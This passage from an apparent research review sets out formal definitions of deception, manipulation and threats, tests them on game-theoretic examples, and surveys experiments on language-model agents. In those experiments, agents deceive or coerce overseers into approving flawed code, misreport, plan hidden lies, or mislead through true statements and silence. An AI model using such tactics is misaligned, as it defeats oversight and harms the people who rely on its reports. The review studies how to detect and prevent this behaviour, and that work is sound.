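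Ordinary bargaining still fails the truth test. In the earlier example, the client offers a contractor a bonus of 3 for hard work, which costs the contractor 2 in effort. Suppose the contractor believes the work is worth 5 to the client with probability 0.4 and 3.5 otherwise. It can accept the 3 or hold out for 4, which the client would pay only if the work was worth 5. Accepting leaves the contractor with 1, and holding out leaves it with 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on average, so it accepts. If the work is worth 5 and the contractor knew this, it would hold out and gain 2. The offer therefore fails the test, although both sides gain from it and the client has told no lie. Many negotiations would fail in the same way, because negotiators rarely reveal the most they would pay.

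Open threats, however, pass the test of whether the target would make the same choice if it knew everything the other agent knows. The robot that must carry a parcel before it may charge already knows all of this, and it still does best to carry the parcel because it has no better option.

### Lies that help the receiver

The client's bonus passes the no-loss test because it leaves the contractor 1 better off. The test can also identify the threat at the charging station if the baseline is free charging. It works less well when a receiver would be better off believing something false.

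In *White Lies*, Erat and Gneezy (2011) used a simple game to study lies that can benefit both the liar and the person deceived. A sender learns the result of a die roll and tells the receiver a number, which may be false. The receiver then picks a number without knowing how the payoffs depend on it. In one version, both get $20 if the receiver picks the number rolled and $30 if not, so both gain if the receiver believes a lie.

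Other payoffs produce other types of lie. *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?* (2020), a review that also reports a new experiment, describes Erat and Gneezy's four types, classified by how each person's payoff differs from what they would get if everyone were honest. The table gives the sign of each difference and the receiver's expected payoff in dollars if the right number earns the receiver 20 and a wrong one adds or subtracts 10.

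| Type of lie | Sender | Receiver | Believes the truth | Hears nothing | Believes the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic white | − | + | 20 | 28.33 | 30 |
| Pareto white | + | + | 20 | 28.33 | 30 |
| Selfish black | + | − | 20 | 11.67 | 10 |
| Spiteful black | − | − | 20 | 11.67 | 10 |

In the white-lie games, a receiver that gets no message guesses correctly one time in six, so its expected payoff is 1/6 × $20 + 5/6 × $30 = $28.33. A receiver that follows a true message gets only $20, while one that follows a lie gets $30. Honest senders therefore fail the no-loss test when the baseline is silence, and liars pass it. If the baseline were honesty instead, both would pass.

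Erat and Gneezy classify lies only by their payoffs. *Are liars ethical* (2014) instead defines a prosocial lie as one told to mislead and benefit the target. A well-meant lie that costs the target money would be prosocial by that definition but a black lie in Erat and Gneezy's classification.

The types also assume that the receiver believes the sender. If the receiver instead avoids whatever number it hears, a lie has the opposite effect on payoffs. In the altruistic game, an honest message would then always lead the receiver to a wrong number, which pays it $30. A lie would give it a one-in-five chance of choosing the right number, which lowers its expected payoff to $28. *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (Capraro, Perc and Vilone, 2019) simulated populations of 500 or more players who tended to copy others who earned more. When lies were spiteful, everyone ended up telling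 the truth and believing it. With either altruistic white lies or selfish black lies, most senders lied and most receivers disbelieved them.

Another weakness of the no-loss test is that it passes policies that benefit the target on average but mislead it into losses in some cases. Suppose the seller in the earlier machine example says "not broken" whenever the machine is good or worn, and admits when it is broken. A buyer that takes this literally gains 4 on a good machine, loses 1 on a worn one and avoids broken ones, for an average of 1, compared with 0 without any information. The policy passes, even though the buyer loses money on every worn machine and would average 1.33 if it always knew the machine's condition.

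### Saying what one believes

The seller and the double bluffer both pass the sincerity test, because their statements are true. Some apparently honest senders may be double bluffing. Erat and Gneezy found that 35% of senders told the truth even though a lie, if believed, would have paid both people more, and concluded that some people avoid lying for its own sake. Vanberg, in *Who never tells a lie?*, repeated the experiment with 106 senders and asked them what they expected the receiver to do. Of the 32 who told the truth, 24 expected the receiver to pick a different number, and 19 of those 24 said they had chosen their message to get the highest payoff. Vanberg didn't reward accurate answers, so this evidence is only suggestive. If the answers are accurate, most of the senders who told the truth were trying to make the receiver guess wrong.

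The sincerity test also rules out some influence that few people would object to. A teacher may tell young children that they can't take 5 from 3, knowing that negative numbers exist. In another experiment by Vanberg, 36 people played in fixed pairs and knew that both partners would always receive the same payoff. In half of the rounds, each got €12 if the receiver guessed wrong and €6 if the receiver guessed right, though only the sender knew this. According to the 2020 review, the senders lied every time. If they had been honest and their partners had followed them, both would have earned half as much in those rounds. Agents with a shared goal can therefore have a reason to falsify information.

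### Knowing the influencer's policy

The publicity test distinguishes two sellers that get the same results on the no-loss and sincerity tests. The first seller says "not broken" of both good and worn machines. A buyer that learns this policy still expects to gain 1.5 by buying, so the seller isn't relying on a mistake. The second calls good machines "good" and says "not broken" only of worn ones. A credulous buyer makes the same purchases from both sellers, but if it learned the second seller's policy, it would stop buying worn machines, so that seller fails the test.

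Bluffing in poker passes this test. In a small version of the game, two players each put 1 into a pot. The first gets a high or a low card with equal probability, while the second always has a middle card. The first player may bet 1 more, and the second must then match the bet or fold. The higher card wins unless the second player folds. In equilibrium, the first player bets on every high card and a third of its low cards, so a quarter of its bets are bluffs, and the second player matches two bets in three. Matching a bet is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 2 = −1 to the second player, the same as folding, so learning the first player's policy gives it no reason to change its own.

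These bluffs fail the truth test, because a player that saw the low card would never fold. They also make the second player lose an average of a third of a point per hand, when it would break even if the first player never bluffed. Sobel notes that equilibria of this kind are typically deceptive by his definition. Yet most people wouldn't say a poker player wrongs an opponent by bluffing.

The publicity test is weak because every equilibrium passes it, whatever threats or deception it contains. For example, suppose that in the betting game Sahbane and colleagues designed, the sender would gain from a wrong bet in one round in ten, and in those rounds it misreports which of the three numbers is correct. A target that knows this still does best to follow every report, because 90% of them are true. The sender could misreport almost half the time before the target had a reason to stop following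 it.

An honest agent can also fail the publicity test, because a target that wrongly distrusts a truthful adviser would respond differently if it learned the adviser's policy. A designer could avoid this error by also asking whether the influencer would lose if the target learned its policy. The adviser would benefit, whereas the seller that says "not broken" only about worn machines would lose sales.

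### Removing the route of influence

All four tests allow some influence. A cruder approach is to allow none. Sahbane and colleagues measured the drawbacks of this approach using path-specific objectives, a method that trains an agent as if some of its effects did not exist.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed the method for parts of the world that they call delicate. A variable is delicate if it is hard to say what value it should have and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The method scores each action *a* as though it had no effect on the delicate variable *Z*:

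score(*a*) = E[utility under *a*, with *Z* as it would have been under a default action].

In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the long path is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. If the person's position is the delicate variable, the agent is scored as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does. Pushing then gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long path. But if the person fell into the river by accident, the agent would take the short path.

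The method removes the agent's incentive to have an effect, but the effect may remain. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a system that recommends articles to users who become more interested in whatever they are shown. Treating the users' preferences as delicate made them change more slowly, with little loss of accuracy. But even a system that recommended articles at random changed users' preferences somewhat. The method therefore makes an agent safe only if its unintended effects are unlikely to do harm.

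When Sahbane and colleagues deleted the arrow from the sender's action to the target's decision in the war game, the sender had no reason to try to prevent an attack, so it signalled honestly by taking the action it preferred for its own sake. But this result depends on the sender's preferences. If weak senders also preferred to defend, perhaps because retreating used up fuel, the same training would produce a sender that always defended, and the target would learn nothing from its actions.

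In the betting game, where influencing the target is the only way to earn a reward, the sender learned nothing.

### Checking each policy for deception

As an alternative, Sahbane and colleagues tested shielding, which checks what an agent is about to do against a safety condition and substitutes something safe if the check fails. Their shield checks whole policies during training, in four steps.

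1. Start with a policy known to be safe, such as honest reporting.
2. Look for a policy that would earn the sender more.
3. For every way the chance events could turn out, check whether the new policy meets the 2023 definition of deception, using the current policy as the alternative in the test of intention.
4. If the new policy never meets the definition, adopt it and use it as the alternative in later checks. Otherwise, keep the current policy and go on searching.

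In the war game, the shield rejects the policy of always defending because a weak sender that followed it would deceive the target. In the betting game, it rejects the occasional false reports because they are also deceptive, but it allows honest reporting.

Sahbane and colleagues report whether each trained sender was deceptive and whether its performance was optimal, optimal for an honest sender, or worse. The table gives the corresponding average payoffs. Those for the betting game are calculated assuming that a correct bet is worth 1 to each agent, that the wrong bet the sender sometimes prefers is worth 2 to the sender, and that a sender that has learned nothing reports numbers at random.

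| Training method | War game (sender, target) | Betting game (sender, target) |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 2.9, 0.9 | 1.1, 0.9 |
| Path-specific objectives | 2.8, 1 | 0.4, 0.33 |
| Shielding | 2.8, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the betting game, the target does much worse with no influence at all than with a sender that sometimes lies. It bets correctly 90% of the time with the lying sender and a third of the time when the sender has learned nothing.

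Path-specific objectives can separate harmful from harmless influence only if the two work through different variables. In the simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, for example, the system could still build users' loyalty by recommending articles they liked, because loyalty and preferences were separate variables. True and false reports reach the target through the same arrow in the causal diagram, so deleting a different arrow wouldn't separate them.

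These two toy games, in which each agent makes a single decision, are a very small test of shielding. The method also needs a safe policy to start from, and Sahbane and colleagues don't know whether the search would find good safe policies in larger games. This shield checks only for deception about a single specified proposition, so it would allow threats and lies about other facts.

### Combining the tests

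The table applies the four tests to the cases above. Loss is the average loss relative to a baseline. The baseline is free charging in the threat case, a hand without bluffs in the poker case, and no offer or message in the other cases.

| Case | Truth | No loss | Sincerity | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A client offers a bonus that benefits both sides | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| An agent makes a robot work for a charge it would otherwise get free | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
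| A sender lies only when the lie helps the receiver | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| A sender tells selfish lies to a receiver that believes them | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| A seller says "not broken" of good and worn machines | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A seller says "not broken" only of worn machines | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| A sender misreports one number in ten | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
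| A poker player bluffs in equilibrium | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| A weak sender defends in the war game | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Requiring both sincerity and publicity works well for influence through information. The sincerity requirement rules out false reports that even a well-informed target would follow, and the publicity requirement rules out true statements that work only because the target misunderstands the speaker's policy. Together they still permit the bonus, the poker bluff and the seller that treats good and worn machines alike.

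Identifying threats also requires the no-loss test, because a threat can be sincere and public. The test should apply only to influence that works by changing the target's payoffs. If it also covered information, it would penalize the honest sender in Erat and Gneezy's game. The designer would still have to choose a baseline for measuring loss, which for threats may depend on what the target is entitled to.

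The truth test is too strict for agents that have to bargain. It suits cases where a mistake by the target would do serious harm, such as when a human is deciding whether to shut down an AI. Ward and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a target does best with a truthful sender, so under those conditions the strict test doesn't make the target worse off.

Helpful lies remain a problem, since they fail the sincerity test and pass the other three. The conflict arises partly because senders in these experiments can choose from only a limited set of messages. If the sender could say "a wrong guess gives us both a higher payoff", it could be honest and get the same result. But this wouldn't help an agent whose partner is better off not knowing the truth.

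None of the tests explains why bluffing seems acceptable in poker but not in the war game. Both bluffs fail the truth test and pass the sincerity and publicity tests. Only the poker bluff fails the no-loss test, even though it seems to be the acceptable one. Poker players have agreed to a game that allows bluffing, but a game's payoffs and policies don't include information about whether anyone agreed to play it. A designer would have to specify separately where agents may bluff.

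## Measuring deception and manipulation among language-model agents

Formal definitions of deception assume the modeller knows every agent's payoffs and policy, but an experimenter studying language-model agents has only their messages and a record of their actions. Suppose the experimenter instructs a seller agent to deceive a buyer agent about a worn machine. The seller says the machine is "not broken", the buyer buys it, and the seller later denies having misled anyone. The experimenter could count this as deception because the seller followed the instruction to deceive, or because of the effect on the buyer. A count of false statements would miss it, and so would a measure of intent that relied on the seller's own account. Experiments have used all four kinds of measure, and the choice often changes the result.

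### Agents instructed to persuade, deceive or coerce

Smith and colleagues mainly measure effects. In three of their five environments, an influencer asks an overseer to approve something it should reject: a software feature that breaks data-protection rules, code with a hidden flaw, or a research report with undisclosed departures from its registered plan. In the fourth, two agents schedule a meeting for their users. In the fifth, two agents do research side by side, and one tries to divert the other to an unproductive topic. In the first four environments, six models played the influencer and three played the target, with 100 runs for each combination of models, scenario and instruction.

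Smith and colleagues instructed the influencer to persuade, deceive or coerce the target, except in the research environment, where they tested only persuasion. They define deception as introducing false inputs into the target's reasoning, and persuasion as supplying information, arguments or framings that make the requested action the target's own preferred choice. In the baseline runs of the oversight environments, the influencer presented its request and accepted the overseer's decision.

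The table shows how many percentage points each instruction added to the overseers' approval rate. One estimate uses every run, and the other uses only runs in which the influencer attempted the assigned kind of influence and followed all the experiment's rules.

| Instruction | Rule-abiding attempts only | All runs |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive | 35.5 | 31.2 |
| Persuade | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Coerce | 15.0 | 5.7 |

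The estimates differ most for coercion, largely because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of its coercion runs. Refusals lower the estimate for all runs, so it reflects willingness as well as ability. Excluding refusals leaves runs that may differ from the baseline runs in other ways.

Smith and colleagues therefore also calculated the effect of an attempt from the assigned instructions alone. If an instruction raised approval by 6 points and led 60% of agents to make an attempt, each attempt would raise approval by an average of 10 points, assuming the instruction had no effect on the other agents' results. This method gives 41.7 points for deception, 20.4 for persuasion and 9.5 for coercion. This assumption is only partly true, and allowing for that lowers the estimates to about 36 points for deception and about 6 for coercion.

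All these figures include the advantage of extra chances to win approval, regardless of the kind of influence. Baseline runs ended at the overseer's first decision, while an instructed influencer could keep trying after a rejection, sending up to four messages in all. If an overseer had a 5% chance of approving by mistake at each decision, the approval rate would be 5% with one decision and about 19% with four. All three instructions had this advantage, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the individual figures.

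It is also unclear whether threats caused the approvals in the coercion runs. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never threatened an overseer, yet it won approval in 18% of its runs, as often as Kimi K2.6, which made threats in 98% of its own. Two models that made threats in every run won approval in only 13% and 12% of theirs. No overseer gave a threat as its reason for approving. If coercion means that the target complies to avoid a threatened consequence, some of these approvals may not be coercion. Smith and colleagues suggest that the overseers may have responded only to the influencer's arguments, or may have given in to the threat and cited the arguments to save face. Repeating the conversations without the threats would help decide between these explanations.

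In the scheduling environment, the influencer scored 1 for its preferred time, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an unfavorable one or no meeting. When it negotiated fairly, it got its preferred time in 2.7% of runs.

| Instruction | Preferred time | No meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

The coercion runs had a lower limit on turns, so the last figure may be too high. All three instructions were very effective at getting the influencer its preferred time, but only deception clearly raised its average score, by 0.28 or 0.29 depending on the estimate. With persuasion, even if all the remaining meetings were at an acceptable time, the average would be 0.363 + 0.288 × 0.5 = 0.51, about what fair negotiation achieved. The failed negotiations also left the target without a meeting, a loss that the influencer's score doesn't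 include.

In the research environment, persuasion raised the share of runs in which the target changed direction by 21.4 percentage points. A language model judged whether the target had changed direction.

### What counts as a false claim

Smith and colleagues told persuading influencers to keep to the documented facts, but 57% of the persuasion transcripts in the oversight environments contain a false claim, compared with 3.5% at baseline. The persuasion transcripts with false claims account for 62% of the approvals. False claims also appear in 42% of the coercion transcripts. The 18.9-point estimate for persuasion is therefore the effect of telling an agent to persuade, which often led it to make false claims. Excluding the transcripts with false claims gives an estimate of 17.7 points, which suggests that persuasion also works without them.

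A claim counts as false only if the scenario's documents contradict it. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it leaves out claims that the influencer couldn't have known to be true. In the code review, most of the approvals that deceiving influencers won without a false claim rested partly on such claims. Carson's definition would cover such a claim if it turned out to be false. But these scenarios are fictional, so only the documents can establish whether a claim is true or false. If they don't, a definition that requires a false belief can't classify the claim. An experimenter could instead count claims made without evidence.

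This gap affects how much lying seems to influence approval. In the deception runs of the data-protection review, overseers approved 48% of requests that came with a false claim and 16% of those without one. In the code review, the figures were 48% and 44%. False claims seem to make little difference there, but the comparison group includes many runs with unsupported claims. The experiment also didn't assign false claims at random, so other differences between the runs may have affected approval.

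Misleading truths escape the count as well. A seller that called a worn machine "not broken" would be following the rules for persuasion.

The overseers could check the documents themselves, which raises a difficulty for Ward and colleagues' 2022 test, the deception incentive. If the modeller treats the documents as something the overseer observes, showing the overseer the truth adds no information, and the test detects no deception, even though some overseers approved requests they should have rejected. As with the credulous buyer, the problem is that the target doesn't make the best use of what it can see.

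### Instructed deception

When an agent lies because an experimenter told it to, this shows that it can lie but gives little evidence about when it would lie without being told to. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a review of deception benchmarks, argues that documented cases already show that models can deceive strategically, and that the open question is under what conditions they will. A refusal to deceive is useful evidence on that question, but it makes a model's ability to deceive harder to measure.

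An agent can act intentionally in the formal sense even when it is following an instruction. If an influencer would stop lying once approval was certain, then by the behavioural test it lied in order to get approval, even though the goal came from its prompt. The source of the goal makes no difference to the target, but it matters for predicting how the agent will behave under a different prompt.

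The false claims in the persuasion runs are better evidence of what agents do unprompted, because the influencers broke a rule by making them. But the same prompt included an instruction to do whatever it took to win approval. Some of the claims may also have been mistakes, and the low baseline rate doesn't rule this out, because baseline influencers had less to say and weren't allowed to argue.

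*DecepEval* (2026) makes deception easier to distinguish from mistakes by stating the relevant facts in its 1,532 test cases. Each case has a neutral version and a version that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict. The nine models tested deceived more in the second version, including models that rarely deceived in the neutral one. This increase is better evidence that the deception has a purpose than a single false answer would be, though it doesn't prove it.

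### The same models in different tasks

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models on 13,590 scenarios in six environments. They combined five instruction framings, ranging from prohibiting manipulation to permitting it, with three levels of incentive and three levels of difficulty, meaning how much the agent needs manipulation to succeed. They define manipulation as distorting, withholding or structuring information in ways that undermine an informed decision, and make no claims about the models' intent. Each environment has its own measure of manipulation.

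| Environment | What the study counts | What this measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstating one's private valuation by more than 10% | Falsehood |
| Debate | Moving jurors' average belief towards a false claim by at least a tenth of the scale | Effect |
| Village Commons | The share of tokens an agent keeps out of a common pool | Selfish play |
| Sales | The share of five answers that are misleading or false | Falsehood |
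| Committee | The extra points an agent privately gives the candidate it favours | Bias |
| Inbox Triage | Hiding messages on a topic that the system prompt discourages | Withholding, and compliance with a hint |

Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how much they manipulated when the framing permitted it. Across the first five environments, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The most manipulative model in Debate was the least manipulative in Sales. They conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate.

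The measures themselves may explain part of this result. An agent in Village Commons that openly said it would contribute nothing, and then contributed nothing, would get the highest possible score without misleading anyone. The Committee measure uses ratings from before the discussion, when the agent has not yet influenced anyone. Models could therefore rank differently in these two environments even if each had a fixed tendency to mislead. With only six models, a single correlation would also have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and none exceeded 0.55.

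The study also found that difficulty had the largest effect in Debate, Sales and Committee, where agents could distort facts about the world. Framing or incentives mattered more in the other three environments, where, in Zaman and colleagues' view, agents misrepresent their goals or future actions. This pattern held for 35 of the 36 pairs of model and environment, but a test that accounts for there being only six environments gives a p-value of 0.106, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The best support comes from Inbox Triage, which the researchers added later, after registering a prediction that proved correct for all six models.

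In Bargaining, two agents split 100 tokens in proportion to the valuations they state. If the true valuations are 10 and 30, an agent that overstates its 10 as 30 gets 50 tokens instead of 25. Misstatements carry a penalty. Five models overstated less as the penalty rose, while Llama hardly responded. The survey *AI Deception* treats this kind of response to incentives as a sign of strategy. By that standard, the five models' false valuations look strategic and Llama's do not, although both count as lies.

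### Admissions and private plans

After each run, Smith and colleagues asked the influencer whether it had said anything it believed to be false. Among runs with a false claim, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The deception estimate restricted to rule-abiding attempts requires both a false claim and an acknowledgement, so it draws more heavily on models that admit their false claims. If two models each lied in 80 runs, and one acknowledged it 18% of the time while the other always did, the estimate would include about 14 runs from the first and all 80 from the second.

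A model that doesn't acknowledge that its claim was false may have believed the claim, or may still be lying. An acknowledgement isn't conclusive either, because a model's later answer need not reflect its earlier state, as in Shkolnikov's game, where a model "reveals" a number it may never have chosen. The forum post *a problem to solve before building a deception detector* adds that calling a model's statement a lie assumes that it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the model.

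A plan that an agent writes before it acts avoids the problem of hindsight. *The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis (Shi, 2026), compares each agent's private plan, announcement and action in games where several agents announce what they will do and then act.

| Plan and announcement | Announcement and action | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Fully honest |
| Different | Same | Intended deceptive |
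| Same | Different | Impulsive |
| Different | Different | Premeditated |

An agent might plan to catch ten fish, announce five and then catch only five. It is labelled "intended deceptive" even though its announcement turned out to be true, so a count of broken promises would miss this case.

*When Agents Lie* reports results from this procedure for three models playing six games over ten rounds. Agents that broke their announcements had usually planned to, and where deception was most common, more than 90% of broken announcements were planned. Shi also tested nine models in one-shot games where the protocol dictated the announcements. In most cases where players broke promises in these games, a language model that judged their reasoning found no awareness of deception.

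Apparent intent to deceive depends heavily on the test procedure. Asking an agent for a private plan before a public announcement may suggest to it that the two should differ. If they do differ, the agent may only have changed its plan.

Agents' reports about other agents were no more reliable. In the repeated games, an agent's stated trust in the others did not predict its payoff. This is a reason to infer a target's beliefs from its behaviour, as in the 2023 definition.

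### Planned silence

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested whether premeditation came from the agents or from the procedure. Four agents running on GPT-5.4 gathered supplies for a shared settlement and could say whatever they liked. Their prompts didn't mention deception or strategy. The agents' private goals aligned with the settlement's survival, competed with it, or were mixed. Each condition had 50 trials of ten rounds.

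| Goals | Deceptive messages | Planned deception, per agent and round |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 28.65% | 4.75% |
| Mixed | 19.31% | 10.15% |
| Competitive | 21.65% | 24.65% |

The messages column measures falsehood and omission by comparing what an agent said with its own record of what it had discovered. The planned-deception column measures stated intent by having a language model compare each private plan with what the agent then did. Aligned agents look the most deceptive on one of these measures and the least deceptive on the other.

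Competitive agents sent about half as many messages as aligned ones. Some planned to hide a discovery and then said nothing, which counts as planned deception but leaves no message to classify. The deception incentive could detect this kind of silence, because it doesn't depend on a message.

The aligned agents rarely planned to mislead, and they all wanted the settlement to survive. Their false reports could be errors or careless exaggerations, which intention-based definitions would exclude. In all three conditions, fabrications became more common as supplies ran down, rising from 5–15% of messages in the first round to 32–41% in the last. These results come from a single model at a low reasoning setting.

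According to Shi, existing tests are poorly suited to detecting deception through silence. Of the 50 benchmarks the thesis reviews, 42% concern claims about the world, and most test for fabrication. Only three touch on misleading by implication, and none focuses on it.

### Deception with mostly true statements

Starace and Soule (2026), in *Intentional Deception as Controllable Capability in LLM Agents*, built an adviser to mislead players of a text-based adventure game. The targets were copies of a small language model playing 36 kinds of character, each combining one of nine belief systems with one of four motivations. The adviser answered a target's questions and steered it towards actions that conflicted with its character. The study mainly measures the adviser's effect on behaviour, using the share of games in which the target stayed close enough to its character. That share fell from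 39.3% without an adviser to 32.0% with one, over 2,863 games.

The study has no honest adviser for comparison, so some of the fall could come from receiving any advice at all, even honest advice. Whether the baseline is silence or honesty matters here, as it does in the formal definitions.

The size of the effect also varies between accounts of the work. *Which Truths to Tell* (Starace, 2026), a dissertation on the same project, reports that "high-performance rates" fell from 71.6% to 57.8%, a drop nearly twice as large in percentage points. The measure or the sample must be different. The dissertation gives a chi-squared statistic of 9.6, but a drop of this size across all 2,880 games it mentions would give about 60, so the percentages may describe only some of the games.

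Compliance with the adviser is a misleading measure of who was harmed. Characters motivated by exploration followed the adviser least often, 58% of the time, but their success rate fell the most, by 15.1 points. Characters motivated by wealth followed it 66% of the time, but their success rate fell by only 4.1 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

Starace and Soule classify 88.5% of the adviser's responses as misdirection, meaning true statements that draw attention to the action the adviser wants, and 10.5% as fabrication. They conclude that fact-checking would miss most of the deception. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) studies agents competing for resources and also finds more evasion and misdirection than outright betrayal.

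The abstract applies the 88.5% figure to "successful deceptions", but the underlying count covers all 35,369 responses, successful or not. The paper doesn't explain how it classified them. One response labelled as misdirection warns of bandits near a trading post, but the printed part of the scene description mentions none, so the true share of fabrication may be higher. The count also has no entry for omission, although the appendix gives several responses that label.

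Even a correct count of misdirection would not show that the targets believed anything false. An adviser that truthfully stresses the attractive side of a bad option may be deceiving the target, or persuading it in Smith and colleagues' sense. Applying the 2023 definition requires identifying a false proposition that the target accepted, but the study records only the targets' actions and their stated reasons.

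Starace and Soule did not tell any component of the system to deceive, so checking for compliance with an instruction would not detect this deception. Asking the components about their intentions would probably not reveal it either, since each had a task that was harmless on its own. The researchers call the deception intentional, but the intention to mislead is clearest in how they themselves combined the components.

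## Detecting harm that no single agent intends

The intention behind Starace and Soule's adviser was that of the researchers who had combined its components. When many agents with different makers interact and cause harm, there may be no intention behind the harm. This is a collective risk because the harm comes from the interaction and may not appear in any single agent's conduct.

The following argument is roughly right, but most of its steps need qualification. Intention-based tests examine one agent's reasons at a time, so they can miss the harm when a population misleads a target without any member intending it. Outcome-based tests catch this harm, but they also flag innocent errors and do not identify who is responsible. What a monitor can detect in a population would therefore depend on the definition its designer chose.

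### Ten testers and a buyer

In a hypothetical example, ten agents each run one test on a component. A sound component always passes, while a faulty one passes half the time. Each agent earns a point for following its instructions, which are to report a pass to the buyer and a failure to a maintenance team. The buyer doesn't know about the maintenance team and assumes that the passes it sees are the only tests that were run. It initially puts the chance of a fault at one half. Installing a sound component gains it 1 and installing a faulty one loses it 3, so it installs the component if it thinks the chance of a fault is below one quarter.

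Suppose the component is faulty and fails five of the ten tests. The buyer sees only the five passes. A faulty component would pass all five tests with probability 1/32, and a sound one would always pass them. The buyer therefore puts the chance of a fault at (1/32) / (1/32 + 1) = 1/33. It installs the component and loses 3, though any one of the five withheld failures would have proved the fault.

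The table applies earlier definitions to this case, using what the buyer actually comes to believe and counting silence as a message.

| Test | Applied to each agent | Applied to the ten together |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 definition of deception | Clears all ten | Clears them |
| Definition in *AI Deception* | Clears all ten | Clears them |
| Task regret, compared with silence | Clears all ten | Finds a loss of 3 |
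| Sobel's deceptive message | Flags all ten | Flags them |
| Sobel's damaging message | Flags the five that saw failures | Flags them |

As predicted, the 2023 definition does not cover this case. No agent's payoff depends on what the buyer does, so no agent can intend the purchase. The outcome-based definition in *AI Deception* does not cover it either, because the agents gain nothing from the purchase. Leaving intention out of a definition is therefore not enough to detect this harm.

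The regret formula fails to detect the harm for another reason. If one of the five agents that reported a pass had kept quiet, the buyer would have seen four passes, put the chance of a fault at 1/17 and still installed the component. No single report changes the decision compared with silence, but the five together do, because without them the buyer would have declined. An outcome-based test can therefore miss the harm when it removes one agent's conduct at a time and detect it when it removes the whole group's.

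Sobel's test for damage comes closest to identifying who could have prevented the loss, picking out the five agents that held proof of the fault. His test for deception also flags the five that truthfully reported a pass, since their silence would have left the buyer slightly more suspicious.

Even the test for damage works only because one report would have been enough to change the buyer's decision. If the buyer blamed a single reported failure on a bad test rig and rejected a component only after two, no agent acting alone could have changed the decision. The test would then detect no damaging message, even though the same five failures went unreported.

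A population can also mislead a target when every report is true and none is withheld. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists correlated failures among similar agents as one of the risks of AI networks. Suppose five agents are copies of one program and share a test rig, so that they all pass a component or all fail it. Five passes then give no more evidence than one, so the correct chance of a fault is 1/3, and the buyer should decline. If the buyer treats the tests as independent, it will calculate a chance of 1/33 and install the component.

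### Telling bad luck from a bad arrangement

The worry about innocent error is justified for single cases. The 2022 deception incentive flagged both the umpire's honest mistake and the submarine's garbled message. The same problem arises here with two honest testers who report everything. A faulty component passes both tests a quarter of the time. When it does, the buyer puts the chance of a fault at 1/5, installs the component and loses 3. A single loss of this kind looks the same as the loss caused by the ten agents.

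The two cases differ over many purchases. After two passes from the honest testers, one component in five is faulty, as the buyer expected. When the ten agents filter their results, the buyer expects 3% of components with exactly five reported passes to be faulty, but all of them are, because a sound component would have had ten. Comparing a target's beliefs with how often they prove right separates bad luck from a misleading arrangement, without needing to know anyone's purpose.

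This comparison detects only targets with a wrong model of their situation, so it would miss the bluff in the war game, where the target knows the sender's policy.

### Group intention and recklessness

A defender of intention-based tests can answer that the test should treat the group as one agent. *Discovering Agents* suggests when this makes sense, since it counts a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions had different effects. The ten testers would keep sending failures to maintenance whatever the buyer did, so they do not meet this criterion as a group and have no group intention to find.

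Suppose instead that a company tries several reporting rules and keeps the one that sells the most components. The rule that hides failures survives because hiding them increases sales, and the company would have no reason to prefer it if sales were guaranteed. An intention test applied to the company and its testers together would detect this. The selection could also come from a training process that rewards sales, even if no person thought of hiding anything. Group intention therefore helps detect arrangements that persist because of their effect on the target, but not those that arose by accident.

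The group test may be necessary even when every member means harm. Suppose each of the ten agents earns a commission on a sale, they agree to hide failures, and the buyer rejects a component only after two reported failures. If the other nine agents' policies are held fixed, each agent could report its own failure without losing the sale. Honest reporting would be just as good for it even without any outcome being guaranteed, so under the 2024 definition of intention no agent intends the sale, although together they lied by omission to get it. If the test treats the ten as one agent, that agent does intend the sale, because joint honesty would have cost it the commission.

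Another reply is to use recklessness, which roughly means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, or Ashton's oblique intent, which covers side effects that an agent foresees as nearly certain. Both depend on what the agents know. An agent whose test failed knows that the component is faulty. If it also knows how the buyer reads the reports, it can work out that the buyer will install the component, and so suffer a loss, if at least two of the other nine tests pass. This happens about 98% of the time, so a definition that counts 95% as nearly certain would apply to the five agents that saw failures.

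An agent whose test passed should put the chance of a fault at 1/3, and in almost all of those cases the buyer will install a faulty component. If a one-in-three risk is high enough to count as reckless, these agents would be reckless for reporting truthfully. To avoid this, the standard of recklessness would have to specify what a reasonable tester does, which the causal model doesn't include.

If each agent knows only its own instructions, none of them foresees the harm, and both replies fail. One could then ask what the agents, or whoever wrote their instructions, should have known, but that is a test for negligence and no longer examines anyone's reasons.

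### What counts as collusion

Most research on harm by groups of agents concerns collusion. Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Failure to cooperate is miscoordination if the agents share a goal and conflict if their goals differ. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as between firms that ought to compete.

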